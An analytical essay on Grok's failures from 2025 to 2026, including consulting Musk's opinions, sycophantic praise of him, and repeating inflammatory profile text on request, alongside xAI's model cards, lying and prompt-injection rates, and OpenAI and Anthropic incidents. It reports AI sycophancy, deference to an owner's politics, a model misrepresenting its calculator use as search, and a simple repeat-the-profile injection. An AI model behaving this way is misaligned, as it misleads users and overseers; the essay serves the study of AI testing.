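Grok 4 also ran searches when asked for its opinion. Willison asked it whom it supported in the Israel-Palestine conflict and demanded a one-word answer. The model's reasoning log showed that it had searched X for posts by Musk containing the words Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas, then used his position as a source. The Decoder reported on 11 July that it did the same for questions about abortion and the First Amendment. When the news site TechCrunch asked about immigration, the log included the line "Searching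 for Elon Musk views on US immigration."

Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon’s Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025) called the discovery that Grok consulted Musk's opinions "far more insidious" than the antisemitic posts. But the official system prompt did not tell Grok to do this, and it asked for sources representing all sides of contested topics. The description would be fair if xAI had ordered Grok to consult its owner. Willison thought Grok had most likely inferred that Musk's opinions were relevant when a question asked for its own, because xAI built it and Musk owns xAI.

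Two comparisons support him. Grok did not mention Musk when asked about the best type of mango. When the question about the conflict began "Who should one" instead of "Who do you", Grok gave a longer answer, with a range of sources and a table of arguments for and against. A hidden rule to follow Musk on politics would probably have applied to both wordings, whereas an inference about Grok's own opinion would depend on the word "you". These are only a few trials of a model whose answers vary, but xAI then gave much the same explanation. It said the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, and looked up what xAI or Musk had said "to align itself with the company".

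xAI responded in two steps. By 13 July it had put a note in the prompt saying that taking preferences from its developers' public statements was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI", and that a fix to the underlying model was in the works. On 15 July it announced a new rule that responses "must stem from your independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of "past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". The words "past Grok" also cover the bot's old posts, so the rule bears on the surname problem too.

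The note of 13 July is more revealing than the other because it attributes at least part of the cause to the model's weights. A new instruction can stop the model from searching for Musk's posts, but it can't remove what the model learned about his opinions in training. The model could still give Musk's answer without a search appearing in the log. To check for that, a tester would have to compare Grok's answers with Musk's known positions on many questions.

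There is no sign that xAI caused this by changing an instruction. New weights and a search tool were apparently enough. xAI wrote that it had "spotted" both faults in Grok 4, but users had published Grok's searches for Musk's views at least four days earlier.

### The "politically incorrect" permission

Reports conflict on whether Grok's instructions still allowed "politically incorrect" claims after the update of 15 July. According to BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses*, xAI "seems to have" removed the permission, along with a line about a "fantastic" dry sense of humor. MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* quotes the permission from the prompt on GitHub, where it applies to claims that are "well substantiated". The Verge's Hayden Field, in *Grok will no longer call itself Hitler*, wrote that xAI had briefly removed the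 line and then put it back. The New York Times dated the line's return to 15 July.

Some of the conflict comes from treating separate products as one. xAI keeps several prompts on GitHub, and Willison describes two changes in the mid-July repair, one of them to a file named for Grok 4. GitHub's record of a change shows deleted lines beside added ones. A reporter who opened one record could therefore see the permission deleted from one file while it remained in another.

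| July 2025 | Prompt | Permission |
|---|---|---|
| 6 July | Public prompt before Grok 4 | Added |
| 8 July | Public prompt before Grok 4 | Removed |
| By 11 July | Grok 4 | Present |
| After the bot's return on 12 July | The @grok bot, revised | Present, on condition of empirical evidence |
| After the update of 15 July | Grok 4 | Present, according to MediaPost; apparently removed, according to BusinessGhana |

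The best-supported reading is that xAI dropped the permission from the older prompt for a few days, and that Grok 4's prompt contained it both before and after the update of 15 July. MediaPost quotes the line, while BusinessGhana reports an impression. Saying that xAI "restored" the permission on 15 July is misleading without naming a product, because Grok 4 already had it on 11 July and the bot's revised prompt also had a version of it.

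This shows only what xAI published, because the products may have changed on other dates. Willison recommended that xAI update the GitHub copies automatically whenever it deployed a new prompt. Reporters could then have checked which lines each product's prompt contained and when they were added.

### Autumn 2025: a false identification and praise for Musk

In September 2025, Grok wrongly named a Canadian man as the killer of the activist Charlie Kirk, repeating a claim that had started with an X account posing as a television station. As in its answer about Cindy Steinberg, Grok appears to have treated false posts on X as evidence of someone's identity, though this time its answer was not antisemitic. Deleting the three lines of instructions that xAI blamed for the July posts could not have prevented this mistake, because Grok still relied on X for news.

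On 20 November, users reported that Grok was praising Musk excessively. It ranked his intelligence with Newton's, put him ahead of the basketball player LeBron James in "holistic fitness", and said he would have risen from the dead faster than Jesus. PC Gamer's *Grok AI temporarily so sycophantic it claims Elon Musk is the best* reports that X users could get such praise on almost any subject, and that the posts had disappeared by the time the article was written. Musk wrote the next day that "adversarial prompting" had manipulated Grok. In a reply quoted by The Daily Dot, one user joked that Musk had edited "the Elon settings for Grok".

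Musk had also blamed manipulation by users in July, and here too it leaves part of the result unexplained. People who ask about rising from the dead want an absurd answer, so their prompts can reasonably be called "adversarial". But asking Grok to compare Musk with an athlete is hardly a trick, and baiting doesn't explain why Musk won every comparison. A tester could look for the cause by asking the same questions about other people. If Grok also ranked another billionaire above Newton, it would probably flatter anyone a user named. If it did this only for Musk, something in its weights or its input made it favor him.

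The timing makes a change in the weights a plausible cause. xAI released Grok 4.1 on 17 November, after two weeks of quietly testing it on live traffic, and Gizmodo found the new model more "eager to please", which is close to how Musk had described Grok in July. But a general eagerness to please would mostly lead Grok to flatter the user, who usually wasn't Musk. A new line in the prompt would fit the timing equally well. Musk did not mention a model version, instruction or update, so his remark does little to identify the cause.

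The July rule about independent analysis didn't prevent Grok's praise of Musk. Under the rule, Grok was not supposed to base its views on Musk's stated beliefs, but a model can rank Musk above Newton without drawing on those beliefs.

At the turn of the year, Grok caused a larger scandal by altering photographs of real people, including children, without their consent to show them in bikinis or otherwise undressed. Masnick and Bode of Techdirt describe the subsequent arrests of users and lawsuits against the company.

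### August 2026: text from users' profiles

On 11 August 2026, Grok falsely accused Musk on X of committing a serious crime and called for him to be killed. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026), Grok was repeating inflammatory text from users' profile descriptions. IBTimes UK called the method remarkably simple, since users only had to ask Grok to repeat the text.

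A person or program that checks only the user's post sees an unobjectionable request for a chatbot to repeat a profile, because the harmful words are in another part of the input. Once the model has received both, copying is one of the easiest things for it to do, since every word it needs is already in the input, and the result appears under Grok's name.

When users asked for an explanation, the bot's replies cited "prompt injection" and described the accusation as a system error with no evidence behind it, according to InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site summarising a Futurism report. Prompt injection usually means placing instructions in material that a model should treat as data, such as a web page, so that the model follows them. The term fits only loosely here because the user openly told the bot to repeat the text.

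Grok is also a poor source on its own workings. When X briefly suspended its account in August 2025, it told users that its comments on Gaza were the reason. Musk called the suspension an error and wrote that Grok "doesn't actually know why it was suspended". Grok was correct to retract its accusation against him, but that doesn't make its diagnosis reliable.

There is no sign that new weights or instructions caused the August posts. xAI released Grok 4.6 the day after them, so that model is an unlikely cause unless the bot was running it before release. It is unclear when Grok gained access to profiles. If the access was recent, the relevant change was to Grok's tools or inputs. If Grok had long been able to read profiles, users may not have found the weakness until then.

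In both July 2025 and August 2026, text written by users steered Grok's public replies, but Grok produced far more of the offensive content itself in July. Users didn't write the list of Jewish surnames, and one of the worst threads began with a neutral question. In August 2026, Grok copied offensive words that users had to write in advance. The later fault is therefore weaker evidence of what is in the model's weights. It may also be harder to remove, because xAI could delete an instruction to match the tone of a thread, but people have good reasons to ask a chatbot to quote, translate or summarise what someone has written.

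A filter on finished answers would avoid that problem, since it works the same way wherever the words came from. xAI had seemed to promise one in its notice of 8 July 2025. Thirteen months later, Grok posted a call to kill a named person. The filter may have covered only hate speech, or xAI may have dropped it, or it may have failed. Distinguishing a threat from a news report that quotes one can be difficult, but a bare demand for someone's death is one of the easier cases.

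The accusation could also come back the way the surname did. Screenshots and news reports now put it next to Musk's name, and Grok may find them when someone asks about him. xAI's July 2025 warning about outside sources applies to questions about Grok, so it would not protect Musk or anyone else the bot has falsely accused.

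## February 2025 to December 2026: what xAI has published about its testing

When the @grok bot praised Hitler in July 2025, the only safety policy xAI had published was a draft. xAI (2025) released two versions, dated 10 and 20 February, and planned to update the policy within three months. Both versions were to apply to "future models not currently in development", so they didn't cover Grok 3, which came out in February. xAI didn't say whether work on Grok 4 had already begun. If it had, the policy didn't cover any model that people could use in July.

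The draft (xAI, 2025) concentrated on requests that could contribute to more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and on loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system. It listed public benchmarks but gave only examples of the limits xAI might set. For honesty, xAI chose MASK, which asks a model a question in a situation that rewards lying, asks separately what the model believes, and counts a lie when the two answers conflict. The example limit was lying on fewer than half of the questions. The draft had no test for hate speech and didn't mention the @grok bot or system prompts.

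The three months ended in mid-May, around the time Grok was bringing up South Africa in unrelated replies. The next version is dated 20 August.

### Grok 4 without a model card

On 9 July, people deciding whether to trust Grok 4 could read the draft policy and the prompts on GitHub, but xAI had not published a model card. Willison complained about the missing card within days. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, contrasted the omission with Musk's own warnings about AI.

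Researchers at rival companies were harsher. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist working on safety at OpenAI, wrote on X that xAI's handling of safety was "completely irresponsible" and that nobody outside the company could tell what safety training Grok 4 had received. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the launch "reckless". He conceded that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had faults in their release practices, but said they at least tested for safety and documented the results.

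Barak and Marks worked for xAI's competitors, and Barak said he had hesitated to post for that reason. Their adjectives therefore deserve somewhat less weight, but anyone could check that the card was missing, and Nolan and Willison, who didn't work for a rival lab, also reported it. Marks didn't have enough evidence to suggest that xAI had done no testing. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety and runs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. xAI had published no results from those tests, which normally concern weapons and hacking and would have revealed little about antisemitism.

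xAI's competitors were also inconsistent about publishing system cards that spring. Anthropic published one of about 120 pages on the day it launched Claude Opus 4 in May. OpenAI published one with its o3 model in April, but released GPT-4.1 the same month without one, arguing that it wasn't a frontier model. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March and published a short card about three weeks later. A late card was therefore not unusual, although xAI took six weeks to publish one for its flagship model and had no earlier card. xAI was more open about its chatbot's system prompts than OpenAI and Google, which didn't routinely publish theirs.

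### August 2025: a limit of one lie in two

xAI published its finished framework and its first model card on 20 August. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) covers two versions of the model, the API and "Grok 4 Web", the consumer applications. It has no results for the @grok bot.

xAI had tested refusals with thousands of requests for help with crimes. Grok 4 answered almost none of them. Adding a jailbreak, a piece of text meant to get round a model's restrictions, raised the rate to no more than 1%. On MASK the model lied 43% of the time.

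One of these tests resembles what happened in July. The testers put some of the jailbreaks in the system message, where a developer's instructions normally go, and the API version still answered only 1% of the requests. xAI left the web version out of this test because its users can't supply a system prompt. That restriction would not have prevented the events of 7 July, when xAI's own software added the bad instructions. The graders were also looking for help with crimes, and the test included no questions about history, so it would not have detected a model that praised Hitler when answering them.

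The card does include a test of political bias, and xAI says that biases in Grok could affect public discourse because people use it on X. The test asks paired questions, such as whether conservatives are more violent than liberals and whether liberals are more violent than conservatives. Another model scores the difference in tone between the two answers as 0, 0.5 or 1. Grok 4 averaged 0.36. That average could come from scores of 0.5 on 72% of the pairs and 0 on the rest, or from scores of 1 on 36% and 0 on the rest, but xAI didn't publish the breakdown. The score is for Grok 4 through the API, although xAI gave Grok's use on X as the reason for the test.

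xAI's main safeguard against lying, bias and flattery was the system prompt. It reported that adding the prompt "sharply reduces" deception and political bias, without giving the rates for the model alone. The published scores therefore belong to a model together with a particular text, which xAI could rewrite in minutes. The card doesn't commit xAI to repeating the tests when that text changes.

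In the framework, xAI (2025) turned the example limit from February into a rule that it would deploy a model only if it lied on fewer than half of the MASK questions. It also limited answers to restricted biology and chemistry questions to one in 20. The company presented Grok's public presence on X as a form of testing, since staff could watch what the bot wrote and respond quickly. It added that its models "do not exhibit high levels of concerning propensities" in real-world settings.

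xAI published that sentence six weeks after the antisemitic posts. By "concerning propensities" the framework mostly means deception and sycophancy, so xAI could say that hate speech was a different matter. But Musk had explained the posts by saying Grok was "too eager to please", which is a fair definition of sycophancy. The filters on finished answers listed in the framework are for weapons of mass destruction and cyberterrorism. If the ban on hate speech that xAI announced on 8 July was also a filter, it isn't among them.

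*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025), a post on the AI Lab Watch newsletter, objected that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment", the danger the limit was supposed to address. xAI had not replied to the author when the newsletter published the post, a week after it first appeared elsewhere.

A week after the framework came out, xAI announced a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, above the framework's limit. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, the company didn't acknowledge breaking its rule. It argued that the model was weaker than Grok 4 and that few people would use a coding tool as a general assistant. This argument has some merit, because MASK measures a kind of lying that rarely comes up in programming. The framework also allowed releases whose benefits outweighed a bad benchmark result. But that exception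 lets xAI release almost anything it considers useful, so outsiders could learn little from the limit about what the company would refuse to release.

### From Grok 4 Fast to Grok 4.7

xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), from September, describes a safeguard that works in the same way as the July fault. When a developer uses the model through the API, xAI's software puts a fixed text in front of the developer's instructions to remind the model of the safety policy. This is sensible, but it means that an error in the same software could remove the reminder without anyone touching the model.

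The next card, xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), came out with the model on 17 November. It reports evaluations run with the "production system prompt", which brings them closer to a test of the product. The card names no products except the consumer apps, so xAI probably did not use the bot's prompt.

In the same card, xAI disclosed that a wrong setting had limited its earlier refusal evaluations to English prompts. It had presented the results in the Grok 4 card as covering all six languages in the test. With every language included, the two versions of Grok 4.1 answered 5% and 7% of the harmful requests. The six languages did not include Polish or Turkish, two languages in which the bot caused offence in July.

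The reasoning version of Grok 4.1 gave dishonest answers to 49% of MASK's 1,000 questions, just under the 50% limit. If its true rate was 49%, it would still score 50% or higher on about one in four new sets of 1,000 questions, so the result doesn't show with any confidence that the model met the limit.

The sycophancy rate rose from 7% for Grok 4 to 19% and 23% for the two versions of Grok 4.1. The test measures how often the model goes along with a wrong answer that a user suggests when asking a factual question. Three days after the release, users found Grok praising Musk above athletes and scientists. The test does not measure that behavior, and a model could fail it often without favoring Musk. This card does not include the political bias test, which came a little closer to measuring the problem.

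By April 2026 xAI was testing how its model behaved when given bad instructions. The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes an automated audit, in which a program builds detailed scenarios that pressure the model to misbehave. In one set of scenarios, the model works as an agent, carrying out a task in several steps, and the testers replace its system prompt with one that encourages misuse. Grok 4 cooperated with the misuse in 16% of these cases, Grok 4.1 in 20% and Grok 4.20 in 32%.

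xAI called the increase a side effect of improvements in following system prompts. This is the most useful figure in any of its cards for understanding July 2025. A developer wants the model to obey its instructions closely, and a model that does so will also obey bad ones closely, including any that arrive by accident. The scenarios concern misuse in general, so the figure can't show how often Grok 4.20 would write antisemitic replies if it received the eleven old lines. It does show that xAI can test for this sort of weakness and will publish an unflattering result.

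Another figure in the card got worse, without a similar comment. The AgentDojo benchmark tests whether text planted in a model's tools can divert it from its task. The attacks worked against Grok 4 in 2% of cases and against Grok 4.20 in 33%. The card's table gives only the new figure, so readers had to open the older card to see the change. In the text beside the table, safety training is described as greatly improving robustness.

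| Model and date of card | Harmful requests answered | Lies on MASK | Planted instructions that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, August 2025 | 0%, in English only | 43% | 2% |
| Grok 4.1 (reasoning), November 2025 | 7% | 49% | 5% |
| Grok 4.20 (single agent), April 2026 | 0% | 27% | 33% |
| Grok 4.6, August 2026 | 0.93% | 1.9%, with new grading | No result |

The 27% and 1.9% in the third column are mostly not comparable, because SpaceXAI changed the grading for its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) so that obvious role-playing no longer counts as lying. The new rule is reasonable, since such role-playing doesn't deceive anyone, but because of the change the figures don't show how much more honest the model became. Under the new rule, Grok 4.5 lied less often than Grok 4.6, on 0.67% of questions.

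The Grok 4.6 card is far longer than the earlier ones, and most of it is about coding, office work and engineering. Its stated main purpose is to describe the model's capabilities, as it was for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 card. The chapter on behavior mentions neutrality at the start but reports results only for honesty and sycophancy. The card has no test of political bias or antisemitism. Five days after publishing it, the company corrected the results of four evaluations, including MASK.

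Grok 4.6 wasn't yet available in X when the card came out, though SpaceXAI planned to add it "at a later date". This makes it even less likely that Grok 4.6 wrote the bot's false accusation against Musk on 11 August. It also means the card couldn't have included a product test of the bot running Grok 4.6, and readers couldn't know whether one would follow.

SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) promised the company's "best-calibrated safeguards to date", presumably meaning that the model refuses more of the harmful requests and fewer of the harmless ones. Deutscher (2026) described these as "safety upgrades" in its headline, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*. The announcement's comparison table covers prices and skills. Grok 4.7 has a new and larger base model, so the safety results for Grok 4.6 can't simply be applied to it.

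At the end of December 2025, xAI (2025) reissued its framework as a "frontier" framework with the same three groups of behavior: potential for abuse, concerning propensities and dangerous capabilities. In the version of 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) committed to fully assessing the risks of its frontier models at least once a year. The limit on lying no longer appears in the sections on risk and testing.

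Between the yearly assessments, xAI "may" run smaller evaluations if the model is updated, a serious incident occurs, a use or integration of the model materially increases risk, or there is reason to think that the earlier assessment no longer holds. The list doesn't include a change to the instructions. xAI could bring one under the last two conditions, but only if somebody already suspected that the change was dangerous. By xAI's account nobody did on 7 July 2025, so the only condition that clearly applies would be the incident itself.

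OpenAI and Anthropic still publish more about how their models behave. SpaceXAI used some of this material in its Grok 4.6 card, which takes rivals' hacking scores from the system cards for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and several Claude models. The OpenAI and Anthropic cards, too, describe models only as they were at release.

### Tests and ratings from outside

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, asks a panel of experts to grade AI companies on their policies, research and published evidence. xAI received a D in both July and December 2025, while Anthropic received a C+ both times. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index gave xAI 14 points out of 100 in December 2025, tied with the image company Midjourney for the lowest score. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, which details that scoring, gives xAI no points for how it tells users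 that their data is used for training.

Both grades depend heavily on what a company publishes, so a firm with excellent private tests and no public ones would get low grades. Neither grade is therefore separate evidence about xAI's testing.

Microsoft had better access because it sells Grok models through its cloud service and tests them first. In *Grok 4*, Microsoft warns customers that the model proved "less aligned" than the others it offers in the same way. Microsoft found a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores on safety and jailbreak benchmarks, but published no figures with the warning. Still, it has little reason to exaggerate the faults of a product it sells, so this is some of the best evidence that the weakness lay partly in the model.

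The Anti-Defamation League's comparison, published in January 2026, is the closest to the subject of the July posts. It covered more than 25,000 conversations with six chatbots about antisemitic, anti-Zionist and extremist ideas. Claude scored highest at recognizing and countering such ideas, with 80 out of 100, and Grok scored lowest, with 21. Grok did poorly in longer conversations, which is relevant because it works in threads. The ADL decided what counted as a good answer, and people disagree about some of its categories, especially anti-Zionism, but this does not easily explain a gap of 59 points.

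For its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), from the same month, Common Sense Media, which advises parents about media, tested Grok's app, its website and the @grok account on X. It rated the overall risk "Unacceptable", criticizing safety failures, weak age checks and failing content moderation. Its main concern was the safety of young people, so the rating is not a measure of hate speech, but the testers did use the service that had failed in July 2025.

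### The people who do the testing

The Washington Post reported in February 2026 that xAI's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. In January 2026, CNN reported that three employees who worked on safety had left, including the head of product safety. Former employees told The Verge that safety was a "dead org" at xAI and that Musk wanted the model to be less restrained.

The last of these accounts comes from anonymous former employees. They may have had grievances, but they agree with the former employee who told The Irish Times in 2025 that staff were changing Grok without enough testing. Musk answered that safety was everyone's job at the company and didn't belong in a separate department. An engineer who changes the bot's software can also test it, and on 7 July 2025 that engineer would have been the best person to do so. But this approach works only if engineers have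 time for the tests and someone can stop a release that fails them, and Musk didn't address either condition in his answer.

### From thin documents to thin testing

Critics have often treated the missing documents as evidence of missing tests. How good the inference is depends on how often a company that tests carefully would publish nothing:

P(thin testing | no card) = P(no card | thin) × P(thin) / P(no card)

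Suppose, with invented figures, that half of companies test their models carefully and half don't, and that 80% of the careful ones publish a model card at launch, compared with 20% of the careless ones. A missing card then raises the probability that a company tested poorly from 50% to 80%. If the company is secretive about everything, and would publish a card 30% of the time if it tested well and 10% of the time if it didn't, a missing card raises that probability only to 56%.

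xAI is closer to the secretive company than its critics allowed. It scored badly in Stanford's index on matters that have nothing to do with safety, such as its handling of data. And it told the public on 12 July, and Congress in August, that it tested Grok extensively. Those statements are self-interested, but the missing card alone doesn't refute them.

The Grok 4 model card, which xAI published in late August, doesn't confirm that the company tested the model before launch. xAI wrote that the results were for the versions "now available", with the system prompt then in use. By that time, the company had already changed the prompt to stop Grok from calling itself Hitler and from looking up Musk's opinions. The card doesn't date the tests, so the scores may come from before the launch, after it or both.

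The results xAI published are more damaging than the ones it left out. xAI believed it was testing in six languages when it was testing in one, and the mistake appeared in more than one model card. It also set a limit on lying and, in the same month, released a model well above that limit. xAI's own publications show both problems, which are signs of hurried work. A company that hid its mistakes would look better by this measure. xAI deserves credit for the correction about languages in particular, which no outsider could have made.

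Ian Bicking, a programmer whom Willison quotes, argued from Grok's behavior rather than from documents. He wrote that if a small change to a system prompt could produce racism and Nazism, xAI must have taken a looser approach to safety than other developers, whose models can't be pushed that far so easily. His argument depends on that comparison being true, but nobody has published a test of the eleven lines on several models. Microsoft's warning and the ADL's scores make his argument more plausible. However, both concern later versions of Grok or different instructions, so they support his general point better than his explanation of that night.

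Even an excellent card would not have covered the update of 7 July, because its tests would have used a prompt without the old lines. Similarly, the system card that OpenAI published for GPT-4o in August 2024 described an earlier version than the over-agreeable one, which the company released in April 2025 and withdrew within days.

A model card could still have given a more general warning. If xAI had measured in early 2025 how the model behaved under hostile system prompts, as it did for Grok 4.20 a year later, a high failure rate would have shown its engineers that any accidental change to the bot's input was dangerous. This would have given them a reason to test even a routine software update on the whole service before releasing it. xAI may have had such a figure privately, but if so, it didn't lead to a test that stopped the update.

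## How a change made after release can be tested

A test could have stopped the update of 7 July 2025 only if it used the instructions as they stood after the update. Even a year of earlier evaluations would have tested xAI's language model under other instructions, because nobody would have thought to include eleven old lines that the company had dropped.

xAI isn't unusual in this. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, compared what nine AI developers publish and found none that lets an outsider confirm that the system now answering users is the one in its safety report. Seven of the nine publish safety figures, so what is missing is mainly the link between the figures and the service. xAI scored 15 points out of 37, slightly below the average of 16.4. A single rater did the scoring from public material, so a developer with good private records gets no credit for them.

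### The kinds of change and the tests they set off

Abraham and Bucknall divide changes made after release into those to the model, those to the system around it (prompts, filters, search) and differences between a developer's chatbot and its API. For July it helps to divide the system further, by what an engineer actually touches, because that tends to decide which tests follow. Companies differ, but the usual pattern is roughly this:

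| What changes | Example from Grok | Tests that usually follow |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Grok 4 replaces Grok 3 | Benchmarks, safety evaluations, trials by staff |
| Instructions | The public edit of 6 July 2025 | A colleague's review, sometimes a short evaluation |
| Tools | Closer integration of search in Grok 4 | Checks that the tool works, sometimes an evaluation of the answers |
| Code | The update of 7 July 2025 | Code review and automated software tests |
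| Inputs | "MechaHitler" appears in search results | None beforehand, because no engineer makes the change |

The update of 7 July was a code change that altered the bot's instructions. It would have passed an ordinary software test, which would have checked that the bot still fetched the thread and posted an answer, because the bot continued to do both throughout the night.

Even careful proposals for retesting can miss a change like this. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning a fixed set of tests whenever the model version, the prompt templates, the ranking of search results or the underlying documents change. Under that rule, xAI would have run the tests on 7 July only if someone had recognized the update as a change to the prompt. *CASPER* (2026), a paper on choosing which tests to rerun, gives a broader list of such changes that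 includes changes to the ordinary code around a model. A simpler rule would be to test whenever the assembled input changes, whatever the cause.

That rule doesn't cover text from outside sources. *Context Scaling* (2026) warns that stored summaries and memories can carry errors from one session to the next and gradually shift what a model refuses, even though its weights stay fixed. Grok's own posts acted like such a memory when Grok 4 found its supposed surname through search. A developer can't test how a model will respond to a web page that hasn't been written yet, so the service needs repeated testing even when nobody has altered it.

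Several changes made at once are even harder to test. *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing guide for businesses, advises validating a new model with the old prompts before changing the prompts. In July 2025 xAI changed the public prompt, the bot's code and the model within four days, so a test that took three days would have been out of date before it finished.

Outsiders can sometimes tell that a service has changed but not how. In October 2025, *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* recorded Grok 4 on the web giving one pseudo-scientific prompt scores from 10 to 92, with an average of 33. Two weeks later the average was 71 and the scores hardly varied, although xAI had documented no new version. Through the API, the average was 24.8 both times, so anyone who tested only there would have concluded that Grok hadn't changed. Musk later reposted a claim that xAI had updated Grok's system prompts, which would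 be consistent with the web results, but xAI published nothing to confirm it.

### Three hundred replayed threads

To replay a thread, a tester takes a conversation people really had on X, removes the bot's answer and has the new version of the service write another. Suppose, with invented figures, that a faulty prompt makes the bot give an unacceptable answer on 1% of hostile threads, and that xAI replays 300 of them. If the threads are independent, the chance of seeing at least one failure is

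1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Now suppose the test software builds its own prompt, without the appended lines, and that the failure rate under that prompt is 1 in 100,000. The threads, the model and the people judging the answers are all the same as before, but the chance is now

1 − 0.99999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.3%

A bigger test barely helps if it leaves out the appended lines. xAI would need about 300,000 threads to get back to a 95% chance of finding a failure, and any failure it found would be one of the rare ones that happen without those lines, so xAI would learn nothing about their effect. The tester has to send the model exactly what the live service sends it.

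Replaying old conversations with a new model can underestimate how often it will misbehave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took users' conversations with one model, had the next model write the final answer, and used the results to predict its rate of misbehavior after release. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A test of 10,000 replays would have a 97% chance of including at least one case at the real rate, but only a 16% chance at the simulated rate.

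Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test environment and the live one, and the researchers suspected that the main reason was a separate pipeline for producing the test answers. They estimated that with a perfect copy of the live environment, no prediction for GPT-5.4 would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI has since fixed the pipeline.

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), replays predicted changes in misbehavior better than the company's usual collection of difficult prompts. When the rate of a misbehavior changed by at least half between models, the replays gave the correct direction in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for the difficult prompts. The paper puts the method's limit at about one failure in 200,000 messages, so testers still need to search for rarer faults.

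The 95% in my invented example would be too high if the threads resembled one another. If the 300 threads consisted of 30 groups of ten, and all the threads in a group passed or failed together, the chance of finding the fault would be only 26%. A grader who missed some of the bad answers would also lower the original 95%, to 78% if the grader caught half of them.

### OpenAI's update of April 2025

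GPT-4o failed in a different way. In late April 2025, OpenAI released a retrained and tested version that users found absurdly flattering. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's earlier, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

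OpenAI updates such a model by training it on good examples, then having it write answers, scoring them with several reward signals, and training it to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, the company had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that users' ratings probably made this worse because people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

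The model then went through OpenAI's usual checks. It generally did well on automated evaluations of its skills and behavior. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, so flattery was unlikely to make a model fail them. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The only warning came from some of the expert testers, who thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. None of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, although some OpenAI researchers were working on related problems. The company released the model because users had responded well, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

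The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took around 24 hours.

Outsiders looked for the cause in GPT-4o's prompt, as they did with Grok's ten weeks later. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had extracted the prompts from before and after the change. The old one included an instruction to match the user's "vibe". Willison (2025) noted in a correction that OpenAI had confirmed this instruction wasn't the cause, that other observers said it had been there for much longer, and that the new prompt was only a stopgap. The instruction is close to the line about tone that xAI blamed for Grok's July posts. GPT-4o is a different model and ChatGPT's conversations are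 private, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that an instruction to match people's tone can be in place for some time without producing anything like MechaHitler.

OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a release, even if the only evidence was a tester's impression and the metrics looked good. It said it would add sycophancy to its pre-release tests, give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also admitted that it had not announced the update because it expected the effects to be subtle, and promised to announce even small updates, along with their known limitations.

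Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune it was concerning that the company had released a model whose goals were so different from the ones it wanted. OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage sycophancy, so the company knew what to look for.

A company can test the exact version it releases and still miss a fault. OpenAI tested the same weights with real users that it later released, but missed the fault because it measured whether people liked the answers. xAI may instead have failed to test Grok with its changed instructions. A decent test for hate speech could have caught the July fault, but only if xAI had run it on that version.

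A retrained model can also have a fault for much longer than a weekend. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that its models, from GPT-5.1 onwards, mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. The company traced part of the increase to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality. No evaluation score fell, and a single mention looked harmless, so the problem grew over several versions before staff investigated.

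### Anthropic's disclosure of April 2026

The clearest recent account of changed instructions is Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. It traces a decline in the quality of the company's programming assistant, Claude Code, to three changes that did not alter the model's weights. On 4 March 2026 the company lowered the default amount of reasoning the model did before answering. A code update on 26 March was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour, but a bug caused it to clear the reasoning again at every later step. On 16 April the company added a line to the system prompt that limited final answers to 100 words unless the task required more.

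In July, xAI's code added text to the model's input that nobody meant it to have, whereas the bug released in Claude Code on 26 March removed text that the model needed. Claude Code's model no longer had a record of why it was doing things, and it repeated itself. Anthropic's bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by the company's own staff. It affected only sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments helped to hide it. Staff needed more than a week to find the cause, and they fixed it on 10 April, 15 days after release.

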